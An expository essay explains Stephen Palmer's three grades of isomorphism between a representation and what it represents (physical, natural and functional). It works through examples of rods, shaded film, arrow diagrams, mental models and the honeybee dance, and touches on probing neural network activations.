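# Physical, natural and functional isomorphism: three grades of match between a representation and the world

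## Two worlds and a mapping: the ideas needed to compare a representation with what it represents

A representation stands for something else, as a street map stands for a town or the height of a mercury column for the temperature of a room. Psychologists and neuroscientists hold that brains contain representations, and many computer scientists hold the same of artificial neural networks, the layered systems of simple computing units behind present-day language models. In his 1978 chapter *Fundamental Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, the psychologist Stephen Palmer examined what a match between a representation and its object consists of, and distinguished three grades of match, which he named physical, natural and functional isomorphism. These grades bear on the open question of when the states of a brain or network that correspond to things outside it also stand for those things.

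Lining up with something is not enough to represent it. The rings in a trunk line up with the age of the tree, but nothing in the tree uses this correspondence. Philosophers who want to say what more is needed often start from maps, as Artiga (2024) explains in *Understanding Structural Representations*. Someone with a map gets around a town by exploiting a structural correspondence, meaning a mapping between map and town that preserves relations, and nobody doubts that maps represent. If a brain has a similar correspondence with its surroundings and succeeds at some task by exploiting it, its states seem to qualify as representations as much as the map does. The argument requires both a correspondence and its exploitation. Palmer's grades concern the correspondence, which could be very close even in a system that never uses it.

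### Palmer's five specifications

Palmer treats a representational system as two worlds, related but separate. The represented world is the things that a representation is about, with the relations among them. The representing world is the things that do the representing, with the relations among those. Dirlich, Freksa and Furbach, in *A Central Problem in Representing Human Knowledge in Artificial Systems*, set out the five points that, on Palmer's account, a full description of such a system has to settle. For a street map they come out like this:

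1. The represented world is the town.
2. The representing world is a sheet of paper with ink on it.
3. The map models some aspects of the town, such as where the streets and buildings lie, and leaves out others, such as noise and the height of roofs.
4. Some aspects of the sheet do the modelling, chiefly the positions of the marks. The weight of the paper does none.
5. The correspondences pair this cross with that church, and one centimetre with a hundred metres.

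People tend to skip the two points about aspects, which leads to mistakes. The usual diagram of an underground railway preserves the order of stations along each line but not the true distances between them. A passenger who measures the diagram with a ruler to decide whether to walk is wrong about point 4, because length on the diagram doesn't represent anything.

Human memory leaves things out in the same way. Palmer's 1975 conference paper, *The Nature of Perceptual Representation*, describes an informal test on people who had worked in one building for at least two years. They could not pick out an accurate drawing of it from among three others with clearly different proportions and numbers of windows per floor. They liked the least accurate drawing best and the accurate one least. Palmer's explanation is that the building stood among other grey concrete buildings in a similar style, and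 people could find it by its position, height or overall size without needing to remember the windows. He gives no numbers, but the test illustrates that a representation can serve its user well while preserving very little.

On Palmer's account, the correspondence must preserve at least some of the relations among the represented objects. Explaining what "preserve" means here takes a little mathematics.

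### Relations, mappings and isomorphism

Suppose three parcels, *a*, *b* and *c*, weigh 5, 3 and 1 kilograms. In mathematics, a relation between two things is the collection of ordered pairs for which it holds. For these parcels, "heavier than" is the collection (*a*, *b*), (*a*, *c*), (*b*, *c*). Suppose also that a bookcase has a top, a middle and a bottom shelf. For its shelves, "above" is the collection (top, middle), (top, bottom), (middle, bottom). A mapping from the parcels to the shelves is a rule that assigns one shelf to each parcel.

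Suppes, Pavel and Falmagne (1994), in *Representations and Models in Psychology*, give the standard definition of an isomorphism. Take a set *A* with a relation *R*, and a set *A′* with a relation *R′*. The two structures are isomorphic if there is a mapping *f* from *A* to *A′* that reaches every member of *A′*, sends different members of *A* to different members of *A′* (it is "one-to-one"), and satisfies, for all *x* and *y* in *A*:

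*x R y* if and only if *f*(*x*) *R′* *f*(*y*).

The mapping that puts *a* on the top shelf, *b* on the middle one and *c* on the bottom one is an isomorphism. Of the nine ordered pairs of parcels, counting each parcel with itself, "heavier than" holds for three, and "above" holds between the shelves in those same three cases. Neither relation holds in the other six. The other five one-to-one ways to put the three parcels on the three shelves fail this test.

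They fail for "above". If the arrangement is turned upside down, with the heaviest parcel at the bottom, "heavier than" matches "below" perfectly. Suppes and colleagues similarly remark that in measurement one may represent an ordering of objects by "less than or equal to" among numbers or just as well by "greater than or equal to". An isomorphism therefore always holds between chosen relations, and a statement that two things are isomorphic is incomplete until the relations are named, as Palmer's points 3 and 4 require.

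It is also not enough for the two sets to have the same number of members. Suppes and colleagues show this with an example, adapted here to parcels. For two parcels of equal weight, "at least as heavy as" holds for all four ordered pairs. For two parcels of unequal weight, it holds for only three, because the lighter parcel is not at least as heavy as the heavier one. No one-to-one mapping can match four pairs with three.

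If a fourth parcel, *d*, weighs 3 kilograms like *b* and joins it on the middle of the three shelves, the "if and only if" condition still holds for every pair, including *b* and *d*, since neither is heavier than the other and the middle shelf is not above itself. But the mapping is no longer one-to-one. A mapping that preserves relations while sending several things to the same place is a homomorphism. Homomorphisms are common in measurement, where distinct objects often receive the same number. Suppes and colleagues state the theorem behind simple ranking: any finite collection that someone can order, with ties allowed, has a homomorphism into the numbers. A homomorphism loses information in one direction, since nobody can tell from the word "middle" alone whether *b* or *d* is meant. Most useful representations lose some information of this kind, and writers on the subject often say "isomorphism"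 where a mathematician would insist on the weaker term "homomorphism".

Three formal properties of relations matter for comparing the two worlds.

- A relation is transitive if, whenever *x* bears it to *y* and *y* bears it to *z*, *x* also bears it to *z*. "Heavier than" is transitive. "Is a friend of" is not.
- It is asymmetric if it never holds in both directions. If *a* is heavier than *b*, then *b* is not heavier than *a*.
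- It is cyclic if a chain of steps leads back to the start. "Comes immediately before" is cyclic among the seasons: spring, summer, autumn, winter, spring.

A relation that is both transitive and asymmetric cannot be cyclic. Suppose *x* bears it to *y*, *y* bears it to *z*, and *z* bears it to *x*. Then, by transitivity, *x* bears it to *z*, so *x* and *z* bear it to each other, which contradicts asymmetry.

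Isomorphisms preserve these properties. Suppose "heavier than" is transitive, *f* is an isomorphism onto the shelves, and *p*, *q* and *r* are any three shelves with *p* above *q* and *q* above *r*. Each shelf holds exactly one parcel. Since *f* preserves the relation in both directions, the parcel on *p* is heavier than the parcel on *q*, which is heavier than the parcel on *r*. By transitivity, the parcel on *p* is heavier than the one on *r*, so *p* is above *r*. A similar argument works for asymmetry and for cycles. So no arrangement of the four seasons on four shelves can match "comes immediately before" with "above". A dial would work, with "next clockwise" as the representing relation, because steps around a dial return to where they began, as the seasons do.

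### The dispute behind the three grades

Palmer drew his distinction to clear up an argument about human memory. In 1973 Zenon Pylyshyn published a critique of theories that use mental images to explain how people perform tasks. The textbook chapter *Theories of Mental Representation* recounts the long debate with Stephen Kosslyn that followed. On the analog view, a person who imagines a scene has it in a format somewhat like that of perception. On the propositional view, the person has something closer to a description, built from units such as SIZE (OBJECT, LARGE). Palmer complained in 1975 that each side liked to compare a reasonable version of its own theory with an unreasonable version of the other, which was easy because "analog" and "propositional" could be interpreted so broadly. He divided the dispute into six smaller ones, such as whether perceptual representations are complete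 or partial and whether they hold quantities or categories. On many of them he favored a compromise, with representations that are analog near the senses, propositional near conceptual thought, and some hybrid in between.

One could imagine testing the smaller questions. An experimenter could show someone a patch of colour between red and orange, but close enough to red that they would call it red, and later ask them to recognise it. If memory stores a position in a space of colours, they should mistake another colour for the patch less often the further that colour is from it. If memory stores only the category "red", their errors should be spread evenly across the reds or cluster around a typical red. Palmer knew of no such experiment, but he expected the result to look more like the first pattern.

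Palmer's 1978 chapter made a more general argument, as Dirlich and colleagues report, that analog representations are intrinsic and propositional ones extrinsic. In an intrinsic representation, the representing relation has the same inherent constraints as the relation it represents. In an extrinsic one, the inherent structure of the representing relation is arbitrary, while that of the represented relation is not. Shelves illustrate the intrinsic kind, because nobody can build a bookcase in which each of two shelves is above the other. With written sentences, which are extrinsic, a person can write both "*a* is heavier than *b*" and "*b* is heavier than *a*", so the writer has to keep them consistent. This distinction shifts the argument from whether there are pictures in the head to where the constraints on a representation come from.

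Dirlich and colleagues illustrate how different the two formats can feel with a puzzle from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a non-verbal intelligence test. Nine fields form a three-by-three pattern with the last field missing, and each complete field contains a small black square. In a version with paper cards, a person can solve the puzzle by sliding candidates into the gap until the pattern looks right. To solve it with propositions, a person gives each field a row *x* and a column *y*, gives the black square a row *x′* and a column *y′* inside its field, notes that *x′* = *x* and *y′* = *y* in all eight complete fields, and concludes that the same must hold in the ninth. The reasoning is correct, but they observe that it looks like a justification someone made up after seeing the answer. They suspected that translating the problem into propositions might take more intelligence than solving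 it some other way. They also thought psychologists were coming to see "analog" and "propositional" as two appearances of one underlying form, and compared this to waves and particles in the physics of light.

Palmer sorts representations into three grades by how the representing relation comes to match the represented one. In a physical isomorphism the two are the same relation, as when greater length stands for greater length. In a natural isomorphism the representing relation has the same constraints as the represented one by its own nature, whether or not it is the same relation, as when darker stands for longer. In a functional isomorphism the representing relation need only have the same formal pattern, even if someone imposes that pattern from outside. Every physical isomorphism is also natural, and every natural one is also functional. Functional isomorphism is therefore the easiest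 to attain, and knowing that a system has it gives the least information about the system.

The terminology can be confusing because the word "isomorphism" has become central to the study of representation, as Isaac (2019) notes in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, but different fields hold it to different standards. In a 1975 definition that Murphy (2025) quotes, the philosopher Hilary Putnam called two systems "functionally isomorphic" when an isomorphism makes both of them models of the same psychological theory. This definition compares two minds or machines with each other, not with the world they represent. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel's "functioning isomorphism" does relate the brain to the world, but it requires the brain to use the correspondence, which Palmer's "functional" isomorphism does not.

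### Looking inside a network

Anyone can inspect both a map and the territory it represents, but a neural network's representing world is a mass of numbers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights set during training, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The output is the unit's activation. A layer of a thousand units therefore produces a thousand activations for each input, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a thousand-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. The distances and directions between points in this space are relations, so they are candidates for Palmer's fourth point.

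Suppose a network takes photographs of parcels and outputs whether one person or two should lift each. To investigate whether it represents weight, a researcher can record one layer's activations for many photographs and train a probe, a separate and usually small model, to predict each parcel's weight from them. The simplest probe is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. If it predicts well on photographs it wasn't trained on, the layer contains information about weight in a form that a weighted sum can recover. This is evidence of a correspondence, but the evidence is weaker if the probe is large and flexible, since such a probe may compute the weight from other information in the layer. Even a very simple probe doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the information it recovers.

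An intervention addresses that gap. The researcher changes the activations while the network is running, say by pushing them in the direction that the probe reads as "heavier", and watches the output. If a photograph of a light parcel now produces the answer "two people", and an equally large push in a random direction changes nothing, the network's output depends on the "heavier" direction. Neuroscientists do something similar when they stimulate or silence cells in an animal's brain and watch its behaviour. But a hard enough push can move the activations to a region that no real photograph would produce, and the network's behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

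## Four rods represented in three ways: what separates the grades

Suppose four rods, A, B, C and D, are 2, 4, 7 and 9 centimetres long, and someone wants to record which rods are longer than which. She could draw a line half as long as the rod for each one. She could cut four patches of film in different shades of grey and let darker patches stand for longer rods. Or she could write the four letters on a page and draw an arrow from each letter to the letter of every shorter rod.

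| Rod | Length | Line | Light passing through the patch | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 cm | 1 cm | 63% | none |
| B | 4 cm | 2 cm | 40% | A |
| C | 7 cm | 3.5 cm | 20% | A, B |
| D | 9 cm | 4.5 cm | 13% | A, B, C |

All three records preserve the order of the rods by length. One rod is longer than another if and only if its line is longer. Likewise, it is longer if and only if its patch is darker, and if and only if an arrow runs from its letter to the other rod's letter. Each record is therefore isomorphic to the rods with respect to "longer than". The isomorphism is physical for the lines, natural for the patches and functional for the arrows.

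### The definitions

Lindsay (1989), in *Qualitative Geometric Reasoning*, explains Palmer's three grades with models and maps of hilly country.

In a physical isomorphism, the representing relation is identical to the one it represents. Lindsay's example is a scale model of a landscape, in which higher points represent higher points. The lines work the same way. Because they have length, as the rods do, they preserve other facts about length as well as the order. Rods A and C laid end to end measure 2 + 7 = 9 centimetres, the same as rod D, and lines A and C laid end to end measure 1 + 3.5 = 4.5 centimetres, the same as line D, even if the person who drew the lines never thought about this.

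In a natural isomorphism, the two relations may differ, but the representing relation has what Palmer calls inherent constraints. These limit how the representing objects can relate to each other, in a way that preserves the represented relation. "Darker than," like "longer than," is asymmetric and transitive, so darkness can represent length without anyone having to enforce either property.

Any four shades that get steadily darker would record the order of the lengths, but representing addition is harder. With the shades in the table, stacking patches happens to work like laying rods end to end. Patch A lets through 63% of the light and patch C lets through 20% of that, which leaves 12.6%, the same as patch D within rounding. If the four patches instead let through 80, 60, 30 and 10%, the order would still be right, but A and C stacked together would let through 24%, far more than D. Lines,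 at the physical grade, preserve every relation among lengths at once. This is lost at the natural grade, where someone has to find a counterpart among the patches for each relation and check that it fits.

A functional isomorphism requires only that the representing relations have the same algebraic structure as the represented ones. Lindsay's example is a map that shows elevation by colour, which works as long as readers treat the colours as ordered. The arrows have the right structure because six of them match the six pairs in which one rod is longer than the other. But an arrow from C to D is as easy to draw as one from D to C, so the person drawing them had to take the order from the rods and impose it on the page. If she added numbers to record how much longer each rod is, she would have to keep those consistent too. For instance, the number on the arrow from D to A would have to equal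 the sum of the steps from D to C, C to B and B to A, which is 2 + 3 + 2 = 7.

These definitions make the grades nested. A physical isomorphism represents a relation by that same relation, so the constraints match and the isomorphism is also natural. Every natural isomorphism preserves the represented relation, so it is also functional. The converses are false, because the patches are natural but not physical, and the arrows are functional but not natural. Palmer also calls the lines and patches intrinsic representations of length, and the arrows an extrinsic one.

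The grade depends on how well a representing relation suits a particular represented one, so the same medium can have different grades in different uses. The definition of "extrinsic" that Dirlich and colleagues give applies only where the represented relation has constraints of its own. Suppose arrows show who telephoned whom yesterday in a group of four people. Any pattern of calls is possible, including calls in both directions and calls in a circle, and so is any pattern of arrows. The two relations have the same inherent constraints, namely none, so by this definition the arrow diagram is an intrinsic representation of the calls. Patches could not represent the calls in this way, because they cannot show a circle.

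A more recent idea, analog representation, overlaps with the upper two grades. In *Structural and Analog Representation*, Maley describes a representation as analog when some physical magnitude in it rises or falls as the represented thing increases, as the height of the liquid in a thermometer rises with the temperature. The lines and the patches fit this description, but the arrows don't. Analog representation is narrower than Palmer's natural grade in one respect, because a natural isomorphism need not involve a magnitude, as the diagram of telephone calls shows.

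### Counting impossible states

One way to compare patches with arrows is to count the mistakes a careless person could make with each. Four letters form six pairs. If every pair gets one arrow, and each arrow can point either way, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to draw the diagram. Only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 of these describe a possible set of rods, because there are four candidates for the longest rod, three for the next longest, two for the next and one for last place. Each of the other 40 diagrams contains a cycle, such as arrows from A to B, B to C and C back to A, which no set of rod lengths could match.

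With four patches of different shades, a person can produce all 24 possible orders and none of the 40 impossible ones. Only one of the 24 is correct for these rods, and nothing about grey film stops her from swapping the patches for B and C. Of the 63 incorrect arrow diagrams, 40 are contradictory and 23 are consistent but false. The inherent constraints on the patches rule out the contradictory ones, but patches can still show any of the other 23.

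The protection matters more as the number of objects grows. Ten rods form 45 pairs, so there are about 35 trillion ways to draw the arrows, but only 3,628,800 of them, or roughly one in 9.7 million, are consistent. The protection also matters more when the drawing rules are looser. If each pair of letters may have no arrow, one arrow in either direction, or both, then four letters allow 4⁶ = 4,096 diagrams. If "no arrow" means "equally long", only 75 of these are consistent, because four things can be ranked in 75 ways when ties are allowed. Four patches, some of which may match, can show exactly those 75 rankings.

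Logical notation is as permissive as the arrows. In Lindsay's example, one can write that D is both below and above C, which no diagram could show.

Pictures can be contradictory, however. Kosslyn notes in *On the Ontological Status of Visual Mental Images* that artists such as Escher regularly draw impossible objects, so the rules that govern real things don't necessarily limit what a picture can depict. In one Escher print, monks climb a staircase that circles a courtyard and rejoins itself at the bottom, though each flight looks higher than the last. The ink obeys geometry, and each mark has one position on the sheet. The contradiction arises because viewers use the conventions of perspective to read heights in the building from shapes on the paper, and those conventions can produce inconsistent results in different parts of the drawing. Calling the picture intrinsic is therefore too coarse,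 because it represents positions in a plane intrinsically but heights in a building partly through rules that viewers bring to it.

The counting test has a limit in the other direction too, since some functional isomorphisms also leave no room for contradiction. On Lindsay's coloured map, each place has one colour and the legend lists the colours in order, so no colouring can show place A as higher than B, B as higher than C, and C as higher than A. The map is still functional because the order of the colours comes from the legend. If it has six colours and someone tears the legend off, a reader has 720 possible orders to choose from. A reader of a map in six shades of grey has only two natural orders to consider, darker for higher or lighter for higher. Impossible states are therefore useful evidence of the grade, but to settle it one has to ask why they are impossible.

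### Inference without a rule

Inherent constraints also save work. Suppose the person has not seen the rods and learns only that C is longer than B and D is longer than C. To record this in lines, she draws one for B, a longer one for C, and a still longer one for D. The line for D is longer than the line for B, so she can see that rod D is longer than rod B without having recorded that fact separately.

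If she uses arrows, she draws one from C to B and one from D to C, which leaves D and B unconnected. To connect them, she needs a rule that whenever arrows lead from *x* to *y* and from *y* to *z*, she draws one from *x* to *z*. If she then learns that B is longer than A, she must apply the rule again to draw the arrows from C to A and from D to A. In general, *n* rods in a chain require *n* − 1 stated facts and leave (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 to derive, so she must derive 3 for four rods and 36 for ten.

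Lindsay regards this as the main attraction of natural isomorphisms. Their inherent constraints let a reasoner do without rules of deduction, which reduces computation. They also help with what AI researchers call the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which stored facts to revise when one thing in the world changes. If someone saws rod D down to 3 centimetres, the owner of the lines redraws one line and every comparison is up to date. The owner of the arrows has to find and reverse two arrows, because D is now shorter than B and C but still longer than A. If she reverses the arrow between D and B but forgets the one between D and C, the diagram contains a cycle from B to D to C and back.

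Lindsay points out, however, that such representations are less general than logic, which can describe anything, and that a reasoner would need a different one for each kind of problem. Descriptions can also be incomplete, which is often useful. Someone who knows only that D is longer than B and C can draw arrows for those two facts and draw none between B and C. If she draws lines instead, she has to give B and C specific lengths, so her drawing will show them as equal or one as longer, and a careless reader might take that for information.

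Lindsay built a program to show how a computer could reason in this way. It takes statements in logical notation and uses a fixed set of procedures to draw the corresponding points, segments and triangles on a grid of pixels. Other procedures read the result. If the program draws a triangle with two equal angles, it can find that two of the sides are equal by comparing them, without a proof of the theorem. Lindsay doesn't require natural isomorphisms to be continuous or to look like pictures. He thinks an ordinary digital program can provide one if its procedures share the constraints of the situation it simulates.

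The grid has a limited resolution, so the program treats two segments as equal when it can't tell them apart. If it can detect a difference of two units but not one, it will treat a segment of 10 units as equal to one of 11, and one of 11 as equal to one of 12, but it will treat the segments of 10 and 12 as different. "Equal" is therefore not transitive. "Detectably longer" is still transitive, so the program won't find a cycle in which each segment is longer than the last, but it may miss real differences. The laws of length hold in a medium only to the precision with which the reader can measure it. People have the same trouble when they compare shades of grey by eye.

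### Mental models

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird based a theory of human reasoning on the advantage that lines have over arrows. In his view, people often reason by building a mental model, a small internal arrangement with the same structure as the situation they are thinking about, instead of applying rules of logic to sentences.

Suppose that somebody hears that an apple is to the left of a banana and that the banana is to the left of a cherry. According to the theory, she builds something like a row:

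apple – banana – cherry

She can then see that the apple is to the left of the cherry, although neither sentence mentioned both. She doesn't need a rule stating that "left of" is transitive, because the row supplies the transitivity, just as the lines did for the rods.

Such a row has the same weakness as the lines: it commits her to more than she has heard. If the sentences are instead "the apple is to the left of the cherry" and "the banana is to the left of the cherry", she might build the same row, which would show the apple to the left of the banana even though that doesn't follow. Johnson-Laird's answer is that a careful reasoner looks for other models that fit the same sentences. Here she would find banana – apple – cherry and withdraw the conclusion. The theory therefore predicts that problems with several possible models are harder and produce more errors, because people forget to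 look for the other models or lose track of them. It also offers an answer to a question that Lindsay lists among the old difficulties with mental imagery: how can anyone reach a general conclusion from an image that must be specific? A conclusion is general if it holds in every model that fits, and a reasoner can establish this by searching for counterexamples, without a rule about the relation itself.

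A model can have an advantage over a rule. Suppose people sit around a circular table, each immediately to the left of the next. Over a short stretch, "to the left of" behaves transitively. Far enough round the table, transitivity fails, because it would put the first person to the left of the last, when the last person is immediately to the left of the first. Someone who imagines the guests in a circle can see where the rule fails, while someone who reasons by the rule has to know when to stop applying it.

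The philosopher Gottfried Vosgerau points out that "natural" has a narrower meaning in the theory of mental models than in Palmer's grades. On Palmer's definition, three tones of rising pitch would represent the row of fruit naturally, because "lower than" among pitches has the same constraints as "to the left of" along a line. So would three shades of grey. The row that Johnson-Laird describes is more closely tied to its object because it represents a spatial relation with a spatial relation, much as a person's perception of the fruit would. If people reasoned about the fruit with something like internal shades of grey, transitivity would still follow from the representation itself, which would still be natural in Palmer's sense, but the theory of mental models would be wrong about the mechanism. We can't tell which kind of representation people use, or rule out a fast, well-practised rule,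 just from seeing that they draw transitive conclusions easily.

### Scoring a partial match

Real representations are seldom perfectly isomorphic to anything, so it helps to measure how adequate a partial match is. One simple measure is the share of pairs for which the representing relation holds exactly when the represented relation does.

Suppose the person swaps the lines for B and C, so that B's line is 3.5 centimetres long and C's is 2. Only the pair B and C is now wrong. The other five pairs are still right, so the score is 5/6, or about 0.83. We could also score the drawing by the largest set of rods it matches exactly. If we leave out either B or C, the drawing is perfectly isomorphic to the remaining three of the four rods, which gives a score of 0.75. Which score is better depends on its use, since the first suits someone who wants to know how often a comparison will mislead her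 and the second suits someone who can discard an unreliable item.

A drawing that scores 0 can carry as much information as the correct one. If the person had drawn the lines in exactly the reverse order, the share of correct pairs would be 0, but the lines would still be a perfect isomorphism for anyone who takes "shorter" to stand for "longer". The least informative score is one near one half. The score also doesn't measure consistency. Reversing any single arrow in the correct arrow diagram gives a score of 5/6. Reversing the arrow between neighbours in the order, such as B and C, leaves a consistent diagram, but reversing the one between A and D creates a cycle, which no set of rods could match. Three of the six possible reversals create cycles.

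High scores are also easy to get by chance when there are few objects. If someone arranges four different lines at random, 4 of the 24 possible orders score 5/6 or better, a one in six chance. Before counting such a match as evidence, a researcher should ask how many other mappings would have scored as well, especially if she chose the mapping after looking at the data. Functional isomorphisms are easy to find for a related reason.

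### Does the natural grade collapse?

Vosgerau also raises an objection to the middle grade. A representation is useless unless something reads and writes it, so it seems fair to count these operations as part of its structure. But with suitable operations, any constraint can become part of the structure. Suppose a computer program stores the arrows and checks each new one before accepting it. If a path of arrows already leads from B to D, the program rejects an arrow from D to B. Complete diagrams can then have only 24 states, the same number as the patches. If the check belongs to the representation, the arrows are as intrinsic as the patches. The same can be done for any functional isomorphism, so every isomorphism would be intrinsic and the natural grade would no longer separate some isomorphisms from others.

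Counting only what is stored, and excluding the operations on it, would be too strict a defence, as an example from Kosslyn shows. A program can hold a two-dimensional grid in a computer's memory although the memory contains no physical grid. Suppose the grid has ten rows and ten columns, each numbered from 0 to 9. The computer stores it as a sequence of a hundred numbers and finds the cell in row *r* and column *c* by looking up entry 10*r* + *c*. The cell in row 3 and column 4 is entry 34, and the cell below it is entry 44, so these neighbours in the grid are ten places apart in the sequence. Kosslyn says one can sensibly speak of adjacency and distance between the cells because of the way the computer retrieves them. Without the retrieval procedure, there would be no geometry to assess. Lindsay's program would also lose its claim to the natural grade if the operations were excluded, because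 he locates its geometric constraints in the procedures that build and read the drawings.

A better reply is that operations can count, but the two constraints have different sources. The constraint on the patches comes from the way film absorbs light, and it would remain if everyone forgot what the patches were for. The constraint on the checked arrows comes from a separate step that inspects each proposed arrow and refuses some of them. The memory could hold the refused arrows, so if a programmer switches off the check, the 40 contradictory diagrams become possible again. The patches need no such check, whereas the program has to search for a path through the existing arrows each time, and a mistake in the search would let a contradiction in.

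The stored grid falls between these cases. Like the patches, it has no step that checks for geometrical contradictions, and no choice of a hundred numbers could produce one. But a programmer could replace the formula 10*r* + *c* with another and give the same numbers a different geometry, which nobody can do to grey film. The geometry is therefore inherent for a program that only reads and writes through the formula, but imposed for a programmer who can change it.

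This reply saves the distinction but makes the natural grade relative. Whether a constraint is inherent depends on what one holds fixed, so anyone claiming that a system reaches the natural grade must specify what that is. This seems acceptable, since anyone claiming an isomorphism must already specify the relations. Isaac warns more generally that judging isomorphism claims by a single criterion across fields would cause confusion. A mathematician who wants to know whether a mapping preserves a relation has no reason to separate the patches from the checked arrows, but a psychologist who wants to explain why a person never contradicts herself about the order of the rods does, because the two cases involve different mechanisms, take different amounts of work and fail in different ways.

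The reply is much harder to apply to a person than to a program, because an experimenter usually can't switch off one mental step and leave the rest alone. Palmer had already described this difficulty in 1975 as one of separating structure from process. If someone performs a task that requires a piece of information, her performance doesn't readily show whether she retrieved that information from memory or worked it out on the spot. A person who answers correctly that D is longer than A may have read it off an inner row of lengths, or she may have followed three arrows and applied a rule twice.

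## A music class and the honeybee dance: why functional isomorphism is so easy to find

The person who drew arrows between the letters of the four rods knew which relation she wanted to record. When nobody specifies the relation, a functional isomorphism is trivially easy to find. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, shows this with a music class in which children and their parents sit in a circle, one parent to each child.

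### Twenty-four pairings

Suppose the class has four children, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each sitting with a parent, *A*, *B*, *C* or *D*. The left-hand neighbour of *a* is *b*, then come *c* and *d*, and the left-hand neighbour of *d* is *a* again. "Left-hand neighbour" is a function (another word for a mapping) *f* on the children, and also a function *g* on the parents. Let *I* be the pairing that takes each child to his or her own parent. Then anyone who starts from a child can step left and cross to the parent, or cross to the parent and step left, and will end in the same place:

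*I*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*I*(*x*)).

Both routes lead from *a* to *B*. Shea calls this a functional isomorphism between *f* and *g*. He means "functional" in the mathematical sense, but the requirement is the same as for Palmer's functional grade.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 one-to-one pairings of the children with the parents, and mathematically they are all on a par. Suppose someone pairs *a* with *A*, *b* with *C*, *c* with *B* and *d* with *D*. Stepping left no longer matches, because from *a* one route now leads to *C* and the other to *B*. But some other function on the parents does match, and Shea gives the recipe for it:

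*g*(*y*) = *I*(*f*(*I*⁻¹(*y*))).

Here *I*⁻¹ is the pairing read backwards, from parent to child. To find *g* for a parent, we go back to the paired child, step left among the children, and cross over to the parent paired with the child we reach. For the scrambled pairing, this takes *A* to *C*, *C* to *B*, *B* to *D* and *D* to *A*. No phrase like "left-hand neighbour" describes that list, but the list still defines a function. If *y* is *I*(*x*), the recipe gives *g*(*I*(*x*)) = *I*(*f*(*x*)), which is the condition for a functional isomorphism. This step doesn't depend on the choice of pairing or of *f*, so for every pairing and every function on the children, there is a matching function on the parents.

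A match is harder to find if someone fixes *g* beforehand as "left-hand neighbour". Once *a* has a partner, the condition determines everyone else's, since *b*'s partner must sit to the left of *a*'s, *c*'s to the left of *b*'s, and so on. There are four possible partners for *a*, so only 4 of the 24 pairings pass. With ten children and ten parents, only 10 of 3,628,800 would. Such a match can also be useful, because someone who knows that it holds can find out which adult sits to the right of *A* by looking at which child sits to the right of *a*.

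A claim that two sets are functionally isomorphic can therefore be very strong or nearly trivial. It rules out most pairings if the speaker names the relations on both sets, but if she leaves the relations on one set unspecified, it implies only that the sets have the same number of members.

### Rotating a dance

A honeybee that has found nectar dances when it returns to the hive. The angle between the dance and the vertical corresponds to the angle between the nectar and the sun, as seen from the hive. If one dance is 10 degrees further from the vertical than another, the nectar it indicates is 10 degrees further from the sun. This claim could have been false, because it specifies both the relation in the dance and the relation in the world that it corresponds to.

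Shea thinks the correspondence holds between possible dances and possible directions. It can't be limited to actual ones, because a bee may dance for nectar that isn't there, and a dance at 84 degrees would have a meaning even if no bee had ever danced at that angle.

The dance reaches at least Palmer's natural grade for direction, because rotations of a dance and rotations of a direction inherently obey the same laws. For instance, both return to the start after 360 degrees. One could even argue for the physical grade, since angles stand for angles, just as lengths stood for lengths when the lines were half as long as the rods.

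Even after we name the relation, more than one mapping preserves it. Four pairings did in the music class, and many more do here. A rule that sends every dance to the direction 90 degrees clockwise of the usual one would preserve every rotation, and so would a rule that adds any other fixed angle. We can't tell from the geometry which of these rules gives the meaning of the dance.

### What fixes the meaning of a dance

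The philosopher Ruth Millikan looks for the answer in evolutionary history. In her theory, a representation stands between a producer, such as the dancing bee, and a consumer, such as the mechanisms in watching bees that turn the dance into a direction of flight. The dance represents the condition that had to hold in the past for the consumer's response to help bees survive and reproduce in the usual way. Bees that followed a dance did well when there was nectar at the corresponding place, so the dance represents nectar at that place.

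Millikan also requires isomorphism, meaning that some ways of transforming the representation must correspond one-to-one to ways of transforming what it represents. A transformed dance can therefore do its job only if the location is transformed correspondingly. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in their *Introduction* to a book of essays on Millikan, show what the requirement is for with the example of beavers, which slap their tails to warn of danger. The other beavers need oxygen to flee successfully, but the slap doesn't represent oxygen. On Millikan's account, this is because the time and place of slaps vary with the time and place of danger, not with variations in oxygen.

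Millikan sometimes writes as if isomorphism were the basic relation between a representation and its object, with biological function needed only to explain how representations can be false. Shea thinks this reverses the order of explanation. He supposes that bees signal distance by the number of waggles in the dance, and compares two rules they might follow. The numbers in his example are invented; in real dances, a longer waggle phase signals a greater distance.

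| Waggles | Smooth rule | Scrambled rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

The smooth rule divides 300 metres by the number of waggles, while the scrambled rule simply lists a distance for each dance. Under the smooth rule, the dance with more waggles goes with the shorter distance in all ten pairs of dances. Under the scrambled rule, this holds in five pairs, which is no better than chance. Yet the scrambled rule is also a functional isomorphism, because adding one waggle corresponds to the function that takes 75 to 300, 300 to 60, 60 to 150 and 150 to 100. There are 120 ways to assign these five distances to the five dances, and the recipe from the music class provides a matching function for each.

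If bees had evolved to follow the scrambled rule, watching bees would fly 60 metres after seeing three waggles, and often enough dancers would waggle three times when there was nectar at that distance. The colony would have eaten just as well, and three waggles would have meant 60 metres. So the meaning is fixed by how the consumers respond and when that response has succeeded. Once these facts have assigned a distance to each dance, some functional isomorphism exists automatically. Shea concludes that the isomorphism plays no role in determining content. He offers this partly in Millikan's defence. Critics had complained that isomorphism was too easy to find to be the basis of representation, but this matters little to her theory if it doesn't rest on isomorphism.

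Millikan also uses isomorphism to explain productivity, the capacity of a system to represent things it has never represented before. Under the smooth rule, six waggles would mean 50 metres even if no bee had ever waggled six times, whereas the scrambled rule assigns nothing to six waggles. Shea explains this by suggesting that a single mechanism may produce all the responses that the smooth rule describes. If evolution favoured that mechanism because it directed bees according to the rule, then new dances that fall under the rule also have a meaning.

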